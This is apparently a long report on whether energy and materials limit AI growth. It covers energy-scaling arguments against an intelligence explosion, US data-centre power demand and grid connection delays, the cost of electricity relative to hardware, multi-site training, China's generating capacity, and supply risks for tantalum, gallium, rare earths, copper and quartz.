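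One reader replied that algorithms had also been improving, and another cited an OpenAI study that found a 44-fold gain in the efficiency of training image classifiers over seven years. A third thought AI would use more power. The sunlight falling on the United States averages about 10^15 watts, at least 10,000 times what the country's computers used. These are fair replies to the idea that progress stops when chips stop improving. The forecast is still unresolved because its earliest date is 2030.

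Hippke went further the next year in *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, which also assumes that intelligence rises more slowly than computing power. Getting an answer in half the time takes more than twice the energy, because some steps have to wait for others and because faster clocks waste more power. Running extra copies of an AI doesn't solve this, because some work can't be divided among them. If a machine that scores 200 on some scale of intelligence uses one kilowatt, one that scores a few points higher might use ten. Exponential progress would then break down before it reached a singularity.

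The argument's weakest claim is that growth will stop before machines reach superintelligence. One commenter accepted that growth must stop somewhere but saw no reason for it to stop near the human level, and argued that ten doublings past that level would transform the world even if progress then ended. Another pointed out that a gorilla's cortex has 56 per cent as many neurons as a person's, yet people are far more than twice as capable in economic terms. Evidently, small differences in hardware can accompany large differences in ability, at least in some parts of the range.

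A commenter also compared the cost of electricity with wages, as readers of Cannell's essay later did, and claimed that a machine 10,000 times less efficient than the brain would still cost less to power than the minimum wage in many countries. That is too generous, because such a machine would use $20 of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. But if matching a brain takes 10^15 FLOP per second, the electricity to do so on present chips costs between two and three cents an hour.

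In another exchange, the commenter argued that physics cannot require more than about 3 megawatt-hours to train a very intelligent mind, because a brain uses only that much by the age of 20. Hippke answered that this leaves out the energy evolution used to produce the 700 megabytes of DNA that a child begins with. The commenter replied that writing 700 megabytes takes about 6 picojoules at the physical limit. Both are right, because copying a good starting design may take far less energy than finding it.

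This leaves hippke's claim about diminishing returns. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question, and write that AI progress would be slow if each further step in ability needed exponentially more effective compute. Energy would then matter a great deal, because developers would have to keep multiplying their power supply or their efficiency to maintain a steady pace. But the underlying cause would be the difficulty of improving intelligence, so cheap electricity would only postpone the slowdown.

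### What AI had done by late 2026

Stiefel and Coggan argue that equivalent intelligence requires reproducing the highest human cognitive abilities, and that this takes as much computing as a brain does. This premise can be tested against what machines have already achieved. Mathematical research is surely among those abilities, and Genewein and colleagues list results that AI produced in 2026, including a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the speed of quantum computers and a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can become infinite in a finite time. AI also translated Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

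All the world's AI drew tens of gigawatts in mid-2026. The equation as published requires at least 10,000 times as much, 970 terawatts, for one machine moderately more capable than one person. AI systems have therefore done work that few people could do while using a small part of the existing power supply and far less computation than a Blue Brain simulation.

Stiefel and Coggan could reply that mathematics is another limited field. They say the same of chess, where a computer beat the world champion in 1997 without being generally intelligent, and they claim that even building a footpath takes more computation than any AI of 2023 could perform. These are reasonable grounds for doubting that present AI matches people at everything. They give much less support to the energy argument against an intelligence explosion, because improving AI consists mostly of mathematics, programming and experiments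 on computers, which have little in common with building a footpath.

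## Electricity for AI: demand and the speed of new supply

Running all the AI chips that the main manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 at once would take about 30 gigawatts, and AI's power needs have been roughly doubling every year. American grids cannot connect new sites that quickly, so some data centres will open months or years late. The main constraint is time. Paying twice the usual price for electricity would raise the total cost of a data centre by only about a seventh, but a new high-voltage line takes around ten years to complete.

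### Present demand

Data centres used 17 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those built for AI used 50 per cent more, according to the IEA. The agency projects that data centres' total use will roughly double, from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3 per cent of the world's electricity. It expects use at AI sites to triple. The projection barely changed between 2025 and 2026 despite booming investment, because shortages of power equipment and chips had made faster growth before 2030 less likely. The agency sees more room for growth after 2030.

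American data centres used 183 TWh in 2024, according to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*. That is about 4 per cent of the 4,390 TWh that the US government expects the country's power sector to generate in 2026 (EconoTimes, *EIA Sees U.S. Electric-Power-Sector Generation*, 2026).

Epoch AI estimates the power demand of AI alone from chip sales. Its researchers use the accounts of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei to estimate how many chips of each type these companies have sold. They multiply these numbers by each chip's rated power, then by 2.5 to cover everything else a data centre needs. The result is 30 gigawatts, about as much as New York State uses at its peak.

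The factor of 2.5 is so large because AI chips need other equipment that also uses power. Epoch AI gives a breakdown for a data centre full of Nvidia's GB200 servers. For every 1,000 watts used by the AI chips, the rest of the server (ordinary processors, storage and internal links) uses another 530. Switches and management computers outside the servers use about 210, and cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment add about 700. The AI chips therefore use about 40 per cent of the 2,440-watt total. That share depends on the cooling. If cooling, lighting and electrical losses added 20 per cent to the computing equipment's power use instead of 40, the chips would account for nearly half of the total.

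The 30 GW figure measures capacity. AI used less than that on average, because chips rarely draw their full rated power continuously, many were sold late in the year, and some probably had no data centre to house them yet. If every chip had run at full power all year, AI would have used 263 TWh, more than half the IEA's total for all data centres.

No equally detailed count exists for 2026, but another doubling would bring the total to about 60 gigawatts by the end of the year. The bank Morgan Stanley expects the capacity of the computing equipment in all data centres, not just those for AI, to grow from 136 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 316 in 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Forecasts 316 GW of Worldwide Data Center IT Capacity* (2026). If data centres kept using the same share of their capacity, they would consume about 1,300 TWh in 2030, over a third more than the IEA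 projects.

### The largest sites and training runs

In November 2026 the largest AI data centre by power was Amazon's, built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its computing equipment at about 1,037 megawatts, compared with an average of 800 megawatts for the city of San Diego. Epoch's estimates come from satellite images, permits and counts of cooling equipment, and about 80 per cent of them should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

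Epoch AI found that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Power has therefore grown 2.3-fold a year and computing capacity 3.3-fold, so each watt does about 40 per cent more computing every year. That matches the trend in the energy efficiency of chips.

At this pace the record would reach about 3,600 megawatts by the spring of 2028. The largest site that Epoch AI expects by then, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 megawatts. According to Epoch AI (2025), companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less, so they could still build a larger site by then, but they would have to start almost immediately.

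The power drawn by the largest training runs has grown 2.2-fold a year and had passed 100 megawatts by 2025. Epoch AI, working with the Electric Power Research Institute, projected future demand from the computation in the largest runs, which grows four- to fivefold a year. Dividing that by the annual growth in chips' energy efficiency (1.4-fold) and in the length of a run (1.1- to 1.2-fold) leaves power growing a little under threefold a year. They forecast that the largest runs of 2030 will draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts, but they do not claim that anyone will be able to supply that much.

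In 2024 Epoch AI concluded that training compute could probably keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, and that power would be the first constraint. Its calculation started from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needed 1,700 watts, including overheads, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run on trend for 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute. But chips would be four times as efficient, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic would halve the power needed, and the run would last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or about 6 gigawatts.

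The forecast assumed that the total power capacity of American data centres would grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030. Ordinary computing would use 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. One company might use 8 of those 30 for a single training run.

That forecast was too cautious about total capacity. It started from 3 gigawatts of American AI capacity at the end of 2023, and its growth rate would have given 6 or 7 gigawatts by the end of 2025. If the United States had half of the world's 30 gigawatts, it already had about 15 by then. Another doubling would bring it to 30 around the end of 2026, four years earlier than forecast. The forecasters had deliberately assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities predicted. They did better on single sites, which they expected to reach 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. The target for the training run was 2 × 10^29 operations, about 400 times the size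 of Grok 4 in 2025. If training runs grow fourfold a year, they will reach that size a little over four years after Grok 4, so the target is still within reach.

### Why new power takes years

The next table lists how long each step takes in the United States. The times come from Epoch AI, the article *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) in the magazine *Works in Progress*, the study *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* by the Washington research institute CSIS, and the newsletter summary of the IEA's report.

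| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Build a gigawatt-scale data centre | 2 years or less |
| Build a gas or solar plant | under 2 years |
| Receive a transformer after ordering it | 2–3 years |
| Connect a new power plant to the grid | 4.6 years (median in 2023) |
| Receive a gas turbine after ordering it | about 5 years |
| Connect a data centre in Northern Virginia | up to 7 years |
| Complete a new transmission line | about 10 years |

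A gas plant can take two years to build, but its turbine may take five years to arrive, so the short construction time helps only developers who already have a turbine. The wait has grown because turbine orders have risen, by 70 per cent in 2025 according to the IEA. Data centres account for only part of that increase. Delivery times for transformers have also grown, from up to two years in 2024 to between two and three years now.

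Much of the wait for a grid connection comes from studies and negotiations rather than manufacturing. Before an operator connects a power plant or a large user, its engineers must simulate the grid at peak demand to find which lines and transformers the new connection would overload. They quote the developer a price for the upgrades. If the developer accepts, they design the physical connection and quote again. The utility starts building only after both sides sign an agreement. For power plants that signed in 2023, the median wait before signing was 34 months.

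Works in Progress blames the queue's rules. Requests cost very little and operators handle them in order of arrival, so developers file many requests for projects they may never build, sometimes for the same project in several places. They have withdrawn 72 per cent of the requests made since 2000. A withdrawal can force engineers to redo their studies of later projects, because those studies assumed that the withdrawn project's upgrades would exist. Data centres have a separate queue with similar problems, which makes it a poor guide to how much power AI will use. In October 2025, data centres asking to connect to the main Texas grid wanted 143.5 gigawatts, while the grid's record demand was 85.9 gigawatts.

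A company also needs permission to build. On 3 November 2026, American voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, as Arshad (2026) reports in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*. In a survey that summer, 61 per cent of adults opposed new data centres in their area. One reason for this opposition is the cost. Researchers at Cornell University estimated that data centres on four American grids paid only 38 per cent of the infrastructure costs that their growth caused in 2025. The effect on household bills is less clear. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 study in which states with growing demand tended to have lower retail prices.

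A delayed approval can leave a finished data centre without full power. 李's *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险*, a Chinese news report, gives the example of Oracle's 1.3-gigawatt site in Wisconsin, which may not have full power until October 2028, or the spring of 2029 in a bad case, because the approval process for its transmission line had to start again. The report also cites a CSIS estimate that the United States will need more than 140,000 additional skilled workers by 2030. It adds that the present workforce can install only 10 to 20 gigawatts of gas power a year. By comparison, the country added an average of 25 gigawatts of gas capacity a year between 2000 and 2010, according to Epoch AI's 2024 forecast.

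### Gas turbines on site

Some developers generate their own power while they wait for grid power. When xAI's data centre in Memphis opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines beside it. Ostrovsky notes that xAI brought 140 megawatts online in 122 days. The generators were rented and small enough to fit on a lorry, but they cost much more to run than a large power station. Nitrogen dioxide levels also rose sharply in nearby districts.

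Generating power on site takes more equipment than meeting the same demand from a grid. On a grid, hundreds of other plants can cover for one that fails, but an isolated site needs its own spares. AI's demand for power also changes unusually abruptly. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, and the load can swing by more than half the site's rated capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that reliable on-site gas power takes 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the site's demand, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines or gas engines. Large turbines for on-site power come from the same manufacturers as those for grid plants, with the same long waiting lists, and the agency doubts that generating on site is faster for big data centres.

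Many of the planned projects may never be built. Kauf puts American on-site gas projects for data centres at 47 gigawatts, of which about a fifth have started clearing land or building. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. Canary Media counts over 100 gigawatts of American gas power planned for data centres, on site or off, up from 4 at the start of 2024. It considers most of the recent growth in planned gas plants speculative.

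Gas also has to reach the site. A plan for Homer City, Pennsylvania, would power up to 4.4 gigawatts of AI computing with what would be the country's largest gas plant, according to The Information. The gas company behind that deal also has a 303-mile pipeline through the Appalachian mountains that took a decade to complete.

### Batteries, solar and nuclear power

Batteries can absorb the one-second swings, and the IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of them by 2030. They are less useful for running a site through the night, because current systems run out after a few hours. A data centre that relied on solar power would need enough panels to run the computers and charge the batteries during the day, plus a backup for runs of cloudy days.

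Other plants on a grid can cover those gaps, and grid solar power and batteries have grown very quickly. In Texas, peak solar output rose from 4 gigawatts in December 2020 to 29.8 in September 2025, and batteries went from almost nothing to 8.6 gigawatts. Technology companies signed about 40 per cent of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

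Nuclear power suits data centres because they run day and night, but little of it will be available soon. Mother Jones (2025) reports that Microsoft agreed to spend $16 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but there are few other closed plants to revive. Data-centre operators have also signed conditional agreements to buy power from small modular reactors, which are designed to be built in factories. These agreements covered 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 45 in 2026. Nobody has yet built such reactors at that scale, so the agreements are better evidence of demand in the 2030s than of supply in this decade.

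### Using less at the peak

A grid has to meet the highest demand of the year, perhaps on one hot afternoon, so much of its capacity goes unused the rest of the time. In Texas, 42 per cent of capacity was unused for half of 2024. Researchers at Duke University studied how many new data centres the existing system could supply if they agreed to use less power when demand peaked. The Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* presents the study as a challenge to the consensus that AI requires an expensive expansion.

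The answer was 76 gigawatts, if the new data centres gave up 0.25 per cent of their annual electricity. This is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year, or running at reduced power for longer. Varun Sivaram of the Council estimated the gain at 100 gigawatts, which he said was more than the American nuclear fleet can supply, though he was about to launch a company to promote this kind of flexibility.

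AI is well suited to such interruptions. Engineers regularly save the state of a training run, so it can stop and resume later with little loss. A company can also send chatbot requests to another region. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* describes the lost hours as a minor drawback compared with the benefit of getting power sooner. However, the 76 gigawatts is a national total, and spare capacity in Georgia does not help a site in Virginia if the transmission lines between them are full. Ostrovsky adds that data centres would already be accepting interruptions if it were easy.

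Texas already applies the same idea to power plants. It connects them before grid upgrades are complete if they agree to cut their output when lines are overloaded, and its connection queue moves faster than any other in the country. Most developers elsewhere still choose to wait for a guaranteed connection, partly because a plant without one isn't paid for being available at peak times.

### Forecasts of a shortage

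Morgan Stanley has published two estimates of the power shortfall for American data centres. The larger, 77 gigawatts, is the 160 gigawatts the bank expects new data centres to need between 2026 and 2029, minus what the grid and equipment already on order could supply, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *大摩：美国AI供电缺口或达77GW 有望催生2400亿美元市场* (2026). The smaller is 32 gigawatts by 2028, or 34 per cent of developers' needs, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026). This estimate covers one year less and allows for remedies such as 19 gigawatts of on-site gas generation and 6 gigawatts of fuel cells.

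The smaller estimate implies that developers want about 94 gigawatts in three years and will get 62. If supply continued at the same pace, it would fill the gap in another year and a half. The bank expects most spending plans to go ahead. In November 2026 it estimated that about 5 gigawatts of American capacity would be delayed to 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026).

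The insurance broker Howden bases its warning on growth rates. Arshad reports that since 2000, power to American data centres has risen by 19 per cent a year and grid capacity by 2 per cent. But data centres took only about 5 per cent of grid capacity in 2025, so growth of 19 per cent adds demand equal to slightly less than 1 per cent of grid capacity a year, under half of what the grid adds. At these rates, data centres would take about 11 per cent of capacity in 2030.

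The shortage Howden describes depends on its assumption that data centres will stay at 5 per cent of the grid. They would then have to get up to 58 per cent of their power, about 110 gigawatts, from elsewhere, which Howden thinks unlikely. But their share isn't fixed, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has projected that they could use as much as 12 per cent of American electricity by 2028.

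The evidence of a shortage is better for particular regions. The operator of the grid that covers the area from Chicago to New Jersey holds auctions in which power plant owners commit to making capacity available in future years. The auction for 2028 and 2029 ended 6,831 megawatts short of what the operator considers necessary for reliability. Other users also need new supply. Enerdata forecasts in *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026) that American consumption will rise by 2.2 per cent in 2026 and 1.6 per cent in 2027. Howden's 2 per cent growth in the grid leaves little margin for that increase.

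CSIS puts the most emphasis on electricity and considers access to chips a secondary concern, because the largest cloud companies "cannot access enough electricity supply" to run the chips they already own. The IEA gives a more balanced account, as it also finds a memory shortage, which it expects to last through at least the end of 2027.

Forecasts of demand are unstable. In July 2026 one research firm predicted that American data centres would need 194 gigawatts by 2035, up from about 106 in its forecast seven months earlier, according to TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026). Anthropic, which buys a lot of computing and wants the government to speed up permits, expected American AI to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. Any estimate of a gap between demand and supply is also uncertain, because it is the difference between two large numbers that nobody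 knows well.

### The cost of power for one gigawatt

In December 2025, Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued instead, in a newsletter called *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The main reason, which Ostrovsky gives, is that energy costs little compared with hardware, so companies that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power.

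The figures for a one-gigawatt site support this. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates that a 10-gigawatt cluster would need $150 billion for servers and $90 billion for buildings, cooling and electrical equipment, which works out to $15 billion and $9 billion per gigawatt. A one-gigawatt site running at full power would use 8.76 TWh a year. That electricity would cost $760 million at 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price that data centres paid according to Epoch AI's 2024 forecast.

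| One gigawatt for five years | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $15 billion | 54% |
| Buildings, cooling and electrical equipment | $9 billion | 32% |
| Electricity at 8.7 cents | $3.8 billion | 14% |

Doubling the price of electricity would add 14 per cent to the total cost. Electricity's true share of the cost is probably lower, because no site runs at full power all the time and real projects can cost more. For example, the 1.2-gigawatt Stargate site that OpenAI and its partners are building in Texas should cost well over $40 billion, or at least $33 billion per gigawatt.

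Building a private power station adds relatively little to the cost of a data center. A gas plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt, so 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts would cost $1.2 to $1.5 billion. Morgan Stanley's estimate of the market for on-site equipment works out at $2,000 per kilowatt, and at that price the same capacity would cost $2.6 to $3.4 billion. Even $3.4 billion is only a seventh of the cost of the servers and buildings.

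These costs explain why developers care more about getting electricity quickly than about its price. If the servers last five years, a year without power wastes $3 billion of their value, about four times the annual electricity bill. A company would do better to pay nearly five times the normal price for electricity for a year than to leave the machines idle.

Electricity is a larger share of the cost in some places. The finance chief of the Chinese technology company Baidu said it can make up about 35 per cent of the cost of running AI models, according to Fortune (2026). With the other costs in the table, electricity would have to cost about 30 cents per kilowatt-hour to reach that share, but cheaper servers or less efficient chips would also raise the share. The share is rising because chips' performance improves by 49 per cent a year per dollar but by only 40 per cent per joule, so each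 year a given sum buys chips that need about 6 per cent more power in total.

This argument shows that AI companies can afford power, but not that anyone can deliver it quickly. When turbines are scarce, a rich buyer may take one that a utility would have bought, which adds nothing to the country's total capacity. Money creates new supply only where there is slack, for example in small generators, fuel cells, batteries and users willing to cut back at peak demand. There has been enough slack so far for AI capacity to double in a year, which counts against CSIS's stronger claims. It is much less certain that there is enough for another three or four doublings. Epoch AI wrote in its 2024 forecast that going beyond about 100 gigawatts would require "unprecedented effort".

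### Training across several sites

A company that cannot get 10 gigawatts of power at one site may be able to get it by spreading its data centres across twenty sites. Epoch AI worked through an example with 23 existing gas plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Each plant would have a data centre beside it, and a 4,800-kilometre ring of optical fibre would connect the data centres.

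Every site would hold a copy of the model. In each step of training, the sites would divide a batch of data among themselves, and each would calculate how its share should change the model. They would then combine their results and update all the copies before the next step. The model in the example has 72 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and each step takes about five seconds. The designers allowed a twentieth of that, or 250 milliseconds, for exchanging results, so that a 100-day run would take at most five days longer.

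Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the ring. Sending the data takes most of the remaining time, and requires a connection between neighbouring sites with 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than half a per cent of the cost of the buildings. The harder problems are getting permits in many states, having more equipment that can fail, and needing more complicated software. Epoch AI expects companies to use single sites until they have to spread out, probably above 10 gigawatts.

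Newer methods need much less data traffic. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, using ordinary links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Each site works by itself for longer between exchanges and doesn't have to stop when another site fails. In tests on Google's Gemma 4 models, the method reached 64.1 per cent average accuracy, against 64.4 for conventional training. The largest training runs involve far bigger models, so the result does not prove that the method works at that scale. Volunteers can also pool computers over the public internet, but Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade to compete with the leading companies.

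Much of AI's work doesn't need such coordination. In 2025 training used about a third of AI's power, and experiments and serving users used the rest. Thousands of experiments can run in different places without exchanging anything until they finish. An intelligence explosion that depended on AI systems running experiments could therefore use many medium-sized sites, and the limits on a single grid connection would matter less.

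### China and the United States

China connected 429 gigawatts of new generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to the Delaware Valley Journal. In 2025 it added 434 gigawatts of wind and solar power alone, while the United States added 53 gigawatts of large-scale generation and storage. The 2025 figures come from Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*, which notes that they cover different categories. Solar panels and wind turbines produce far less than their rated power on average, but even at a fifth of it, the wind and solar capacity China added in 2025 would supply 87 gigawatts, more than all the world's data centres drew on average that year.

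China has also built long-distance lines to move that power. Some carry over 10 gigawatts, compared with 6 or 7 for the highest-capacity American corridors. Fortune reports that Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030, three times what data centres worldwide will need. Electricity in China's western provinces can cost as little as 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

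The American delays therefore do not reflect a physical limit on how fast a large country can add power. The United States increased its electricity use by 5 per cent a year or more between the 1950s and the 1970s. The same rate today would add about 25 gigawatts of average supply every year, although rebuilding the workforce and factories after two decades of almost flat demand would take time.

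China has abundant electricity but does not yet have the largest AI data centres. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's biggest, has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the main reason is a shortage of advanced chips.

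## Coltan, gallium, helium and other materials

AI hardware depends on several materials that only a few countries supply. In 2026, landslides, a war and trade disputes disrupted some of those supplies. None of these materials looks scarce enough in the ground to stop AI capacity from growing tenfold. A sudden loss of all helium or high-purity quartz could halt chip factories for months. Shortages of tantalum, gallium, rare earths or copper would mostly raise costs and delay equipment.

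### What tantalum does in a server

Coltan is an ore that contains two similar metals, niobium and tantalum. In central Africa, people dig most of it by hand and wash away the lighter soil. A refinery dissolves the ore in hydrofluoric acid, separates the tantalum from the niobium with a solvent, and crystallises the tantalum as a salt. Heating the salt with sodium turns it into tantalum powder.

About a third of all tantalum goes into capacitors, according to Yicai Global's *AI Demand, African Supply Disruptions Send Tantalum Prices Higher* (2026). The other main uses are heat-resistant alloys and the thin metal films inside chips. A capacitor stores a small electric charge and can release it very quickly. An AI chip that uses 1,000 watts at 0.7 volts draws about 1,400 amperes, and its demand can jump faster than the power supply can respond. Without capacitors nearby to supply the extra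 charge, the voltage would dip and the chip would make errors. Designers use small capacitors for the fastest changes and larger ones for slower swings (Zednicek, *AI Hardware Development and Its Consequences for Passive Electronic Components*, 2025).

Tantalum suits the larger capacitors because it holds a lot of charge in a small space. The charge a capacitor can hold at a given voltage rises with the area of its plates and falls with the thickness of the insulator between them. Manufacturers press tantalum powder into a porous pellet, whose grains have a very large total surface area. They then grow an insulating oxide layer, often less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick, on the grains. In the type that AI servers mainly use, a conductive plastic fills the pores and lets the charge out with little resistance. Demand for these capacitors is growing partly because servers use more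 power in the same space. The IEA reports that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025.

### Congo, Rwanda and the Rubaya mines

Friedline (2026), in *Tantalum*, written for the US Geological Survey's annual summary, estimates that the world's mines produced about 2,500 tonnes of tantalum in 2025. The Democratic Republic of Congo produced 1,300 tonnes and Rwanda 400, together 68 per cent of the total.

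Most of the listed reserves, the deposits that companies can mine profitably today, are elsewhere. Friedline lists 240,000 tonnes in China, 120,000 in Australia and 40,000 in Brazil, which together equal about 160 years of world output at the 2025 rate. Under a stricter reporting standard, Australia has only 33,000 tonnes, which would reduce the total to 125 years. But the survey has no figures for Congo or Rwanda, so the true total must be higher. China, Australia and Brazil have nearly all the listed reserves but mined only 320 tonnes in 2025.

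The Rubaya mines in eastern Congo supply about 15 per cent of the world's coltan. The Rwandan-backed armed group M23 has held them since April 2024, according to a statement by the campaign group Global Witness on allAfrica (2026). Global Witness found that at least five of Rwanda's seven biggest coltan exporters buy ore smuggled from Rubaya, so some of Rwanda's 400 tonnes may be Congolese. An earlier Global Witness investigation, also on allAfrica, traced more than 2,000 tonnes of smuggled coltan into world markets.

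Global Witness cites a 2024 report by UN experts as evidence that the scale of the smuggling is unprecedented and that M23 earns revenue from the mines. It also cites a Human Rights Watch report on arbitrary detention, killings and forced recruitment. Amnesty International, in allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026), accuses M23 fighters of abusing miners and says that the plunder of gold and coltan may amount to the war crime of pillage.

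The occupation seems to have changed who profits from the ore more than how much reaches the market, since Congo's estimated output rose slightly in 2025. Heavy rain did more to cut supply, causing landslides in January and March 2026 that shut Rubaya completely, an analyst told Yicai Global. By mid-March tantalum ore had reached its highest price in more than two decades, according to Reuters' *Tantalite prices jump to over two-decade high on Congo supply fears* (2026). In China, tantalum metal rose from 2,600 yuan per kilogram at the end of 2025 to 7,300 in March, then fell to 6,900 (about $1,028) in June.

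Global Witness worries that higher prices give armed groups more reason to seize mines. AI's demand for tantalum could therefore worsen the conflict even if the metal never runs short.

### Tantalum for ten times as many AI servers

A rough estimate of how much tantalum AI needs can start from power. Epoch AI estimates that AI had 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, including cooling and networks. By its breakdown, servers use about 63 per cent of that, or 19 gigawatts. A rack with 72 of Nvidia's GB200-generation chips uses 124 kilowatts, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. If all AI ran on such racks, there would be about 150,000 of them, and tenfold growth would take another 1.4 million.

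The number of capacitors per rack is much less certain. Yicai Global cites a broker's estimate that an ordinary server has 30 to 50 tantalum capacitors and a "GB200 server" 3,000 to 5,000. "Server" here could mean a whole rack or one of its 18 trays of processors. The amount of tantalum in each capacitor also varies. KEMET's *Material Declaration Tantalum MnO2 Surface Mount Capacitor (T49X series)* (2022) lists 22 milligrams for a small model and 109 for a larger one. These are an older type without the conductive plastic, and the tantalum estimate assumes that the newer type contains similar amounts.

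The first row of the table uses a figure from the price-reporting agency Argus, which says the board that houses an H100 has up to 25 tantalum capacitors.

| Capacitors per 72 chips | Tantalum per rack | For 1.4 million racks | Share of 2025 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 (as on H100 boards) | 40–196 g | 55–270 t | 2–11% |
| 3,000–5,000 ("server" means a rack) | 66–545 g | 90–760 t | 4–30% |
| 54,000–90,000 ("server" means a tray) | 1.2–9.8 kg | 1,700–14,000 t | 68–560% |

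The middle row is the most plausible. It implies 42 to 69 capacitors per chip, not far above the H100 figure, which covers only one board. The high end of the last row, 9.8 kilograms per rack, is almost certainly wrong. AI capacity roughly doubled in 2025, adding the equivalent of about 75,000 racks. At that rate, they would have used 735 tonnes of tantalum, nearly all that went into capacitors of any kind. Yet notebook computers were still the biggest market for the plastic-filled type in October 2025, according to Argus' *Q&A* (2025). The low end of the row is harder to rule out.

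At one doubling a year, tenfold growth takes a little over three years. On the middle row, AI would then need at most about 230 tonnes a year on average, less than the 375 or so that Rubaya supplied before the landslides. That is a lot of new demand for a small industry, but AI companies could afford the tantalum. At the June 2026 price, 545 grams costs $560. If servers cost $15 billion per gigawatt, as Epoch AI estimates, a rack costs about $3 million. Even a hundredfold rise in the tantalum price would add less than 2 per cent to the cost of a rack.

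### Gallium, germanium, rare earths, copper and quartz

| Material | What it does | Main producers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Power converters, lasers for optical links | China, nearly all | Export ban |
| Germanium | Optical fibre, some transistors | China, over half | Export ban |
| Rare earths | Magnets, fibre amplifiers, turbine coatings | China, over 90% of refining | Concentrated refining, export controls |
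| Copper | Wiring in chips, racks and grids | Chile, Congo and Peru mine it; China refines the most | Slow growth of mining |
| High-purity quartz | Crucibles for growing silicon crystals | United States, mostly one town | One location |
| Helium | Cooling wafers during manufacture | United States, Qatar, Russia | War, export bans |

Gallium is a by-product of refining bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Bauxite contains roughly 50 grams of gallium per tonne, so about 20,000 tonnes of gallium pass through the industry each year, but refiners recover less than 1,000. Most of that production is in China because refiners there installed the recovery equipment.

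In data centres, gallium nitride switches can convert power with little loss at high voltage. Zednicek describes Nvidia's plan to supply racks at 800 volts from 2027, using gallium nitride or silicon carbide switches, and says this could improve overall efficiency by up to 5 per cent. A data centre without gallium could use silicon carbide, or keep the older system and give up that gain. Germanium, which comes mainly from zinc refining and coal ash, helps keep light inside the core of an optical fibre.

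Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Neodymium makes strong magnets for fans, hard drives and wind turbines, and small amounts of dysprosium and terbium keep those magnets working when they get hot. Erbium amplifies light in long optical fibres, and yttrium goes into the heat-resistant coatings of gas turbines. Many countries have deposits, but Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that China refines more than 90 per cent of the supply. The metals are chemically similar, so separating them takes many stages of processing and produces a lot of waste, which is why other countries left most of it to China.

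Copper is the material AI needs in bulk. If a data centre uses 30 tonnes per megawatt, adding 270 gigawatts would take about 8 million tonnes, a third of what the world mines in a year. Spread over three years, that is about a tenth of output, before counting new power lines and transformers. Higher voltages reduce the amount needed. Moving a rack from 12 volts to 48 cuts the current to a quarter and the losses in a wire, which rise with the square of the current, to a sixteenth. Going from 54 volts to 800 cuts the current another 15-fold, which lets much thinner copper carry the same power.

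Quartz is common, but little of it is pure enough for chipmaking. To grow a silicon crystal, manufacturers melt silicon in a quartz crucible at over 1,400 °C, and any impurity in the crucible can end up in the crystal. Most of the purest natural quartz comes from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene flooded the area in September 2024 and halted both companies mining there, but they restarted within weeks, and existing stocks met demand in the meantime. A longer closure would force manufacturers to use synthetic or more heavily purified quartz, which costs more and takes time to scale up.

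### China's export controls in late 2026

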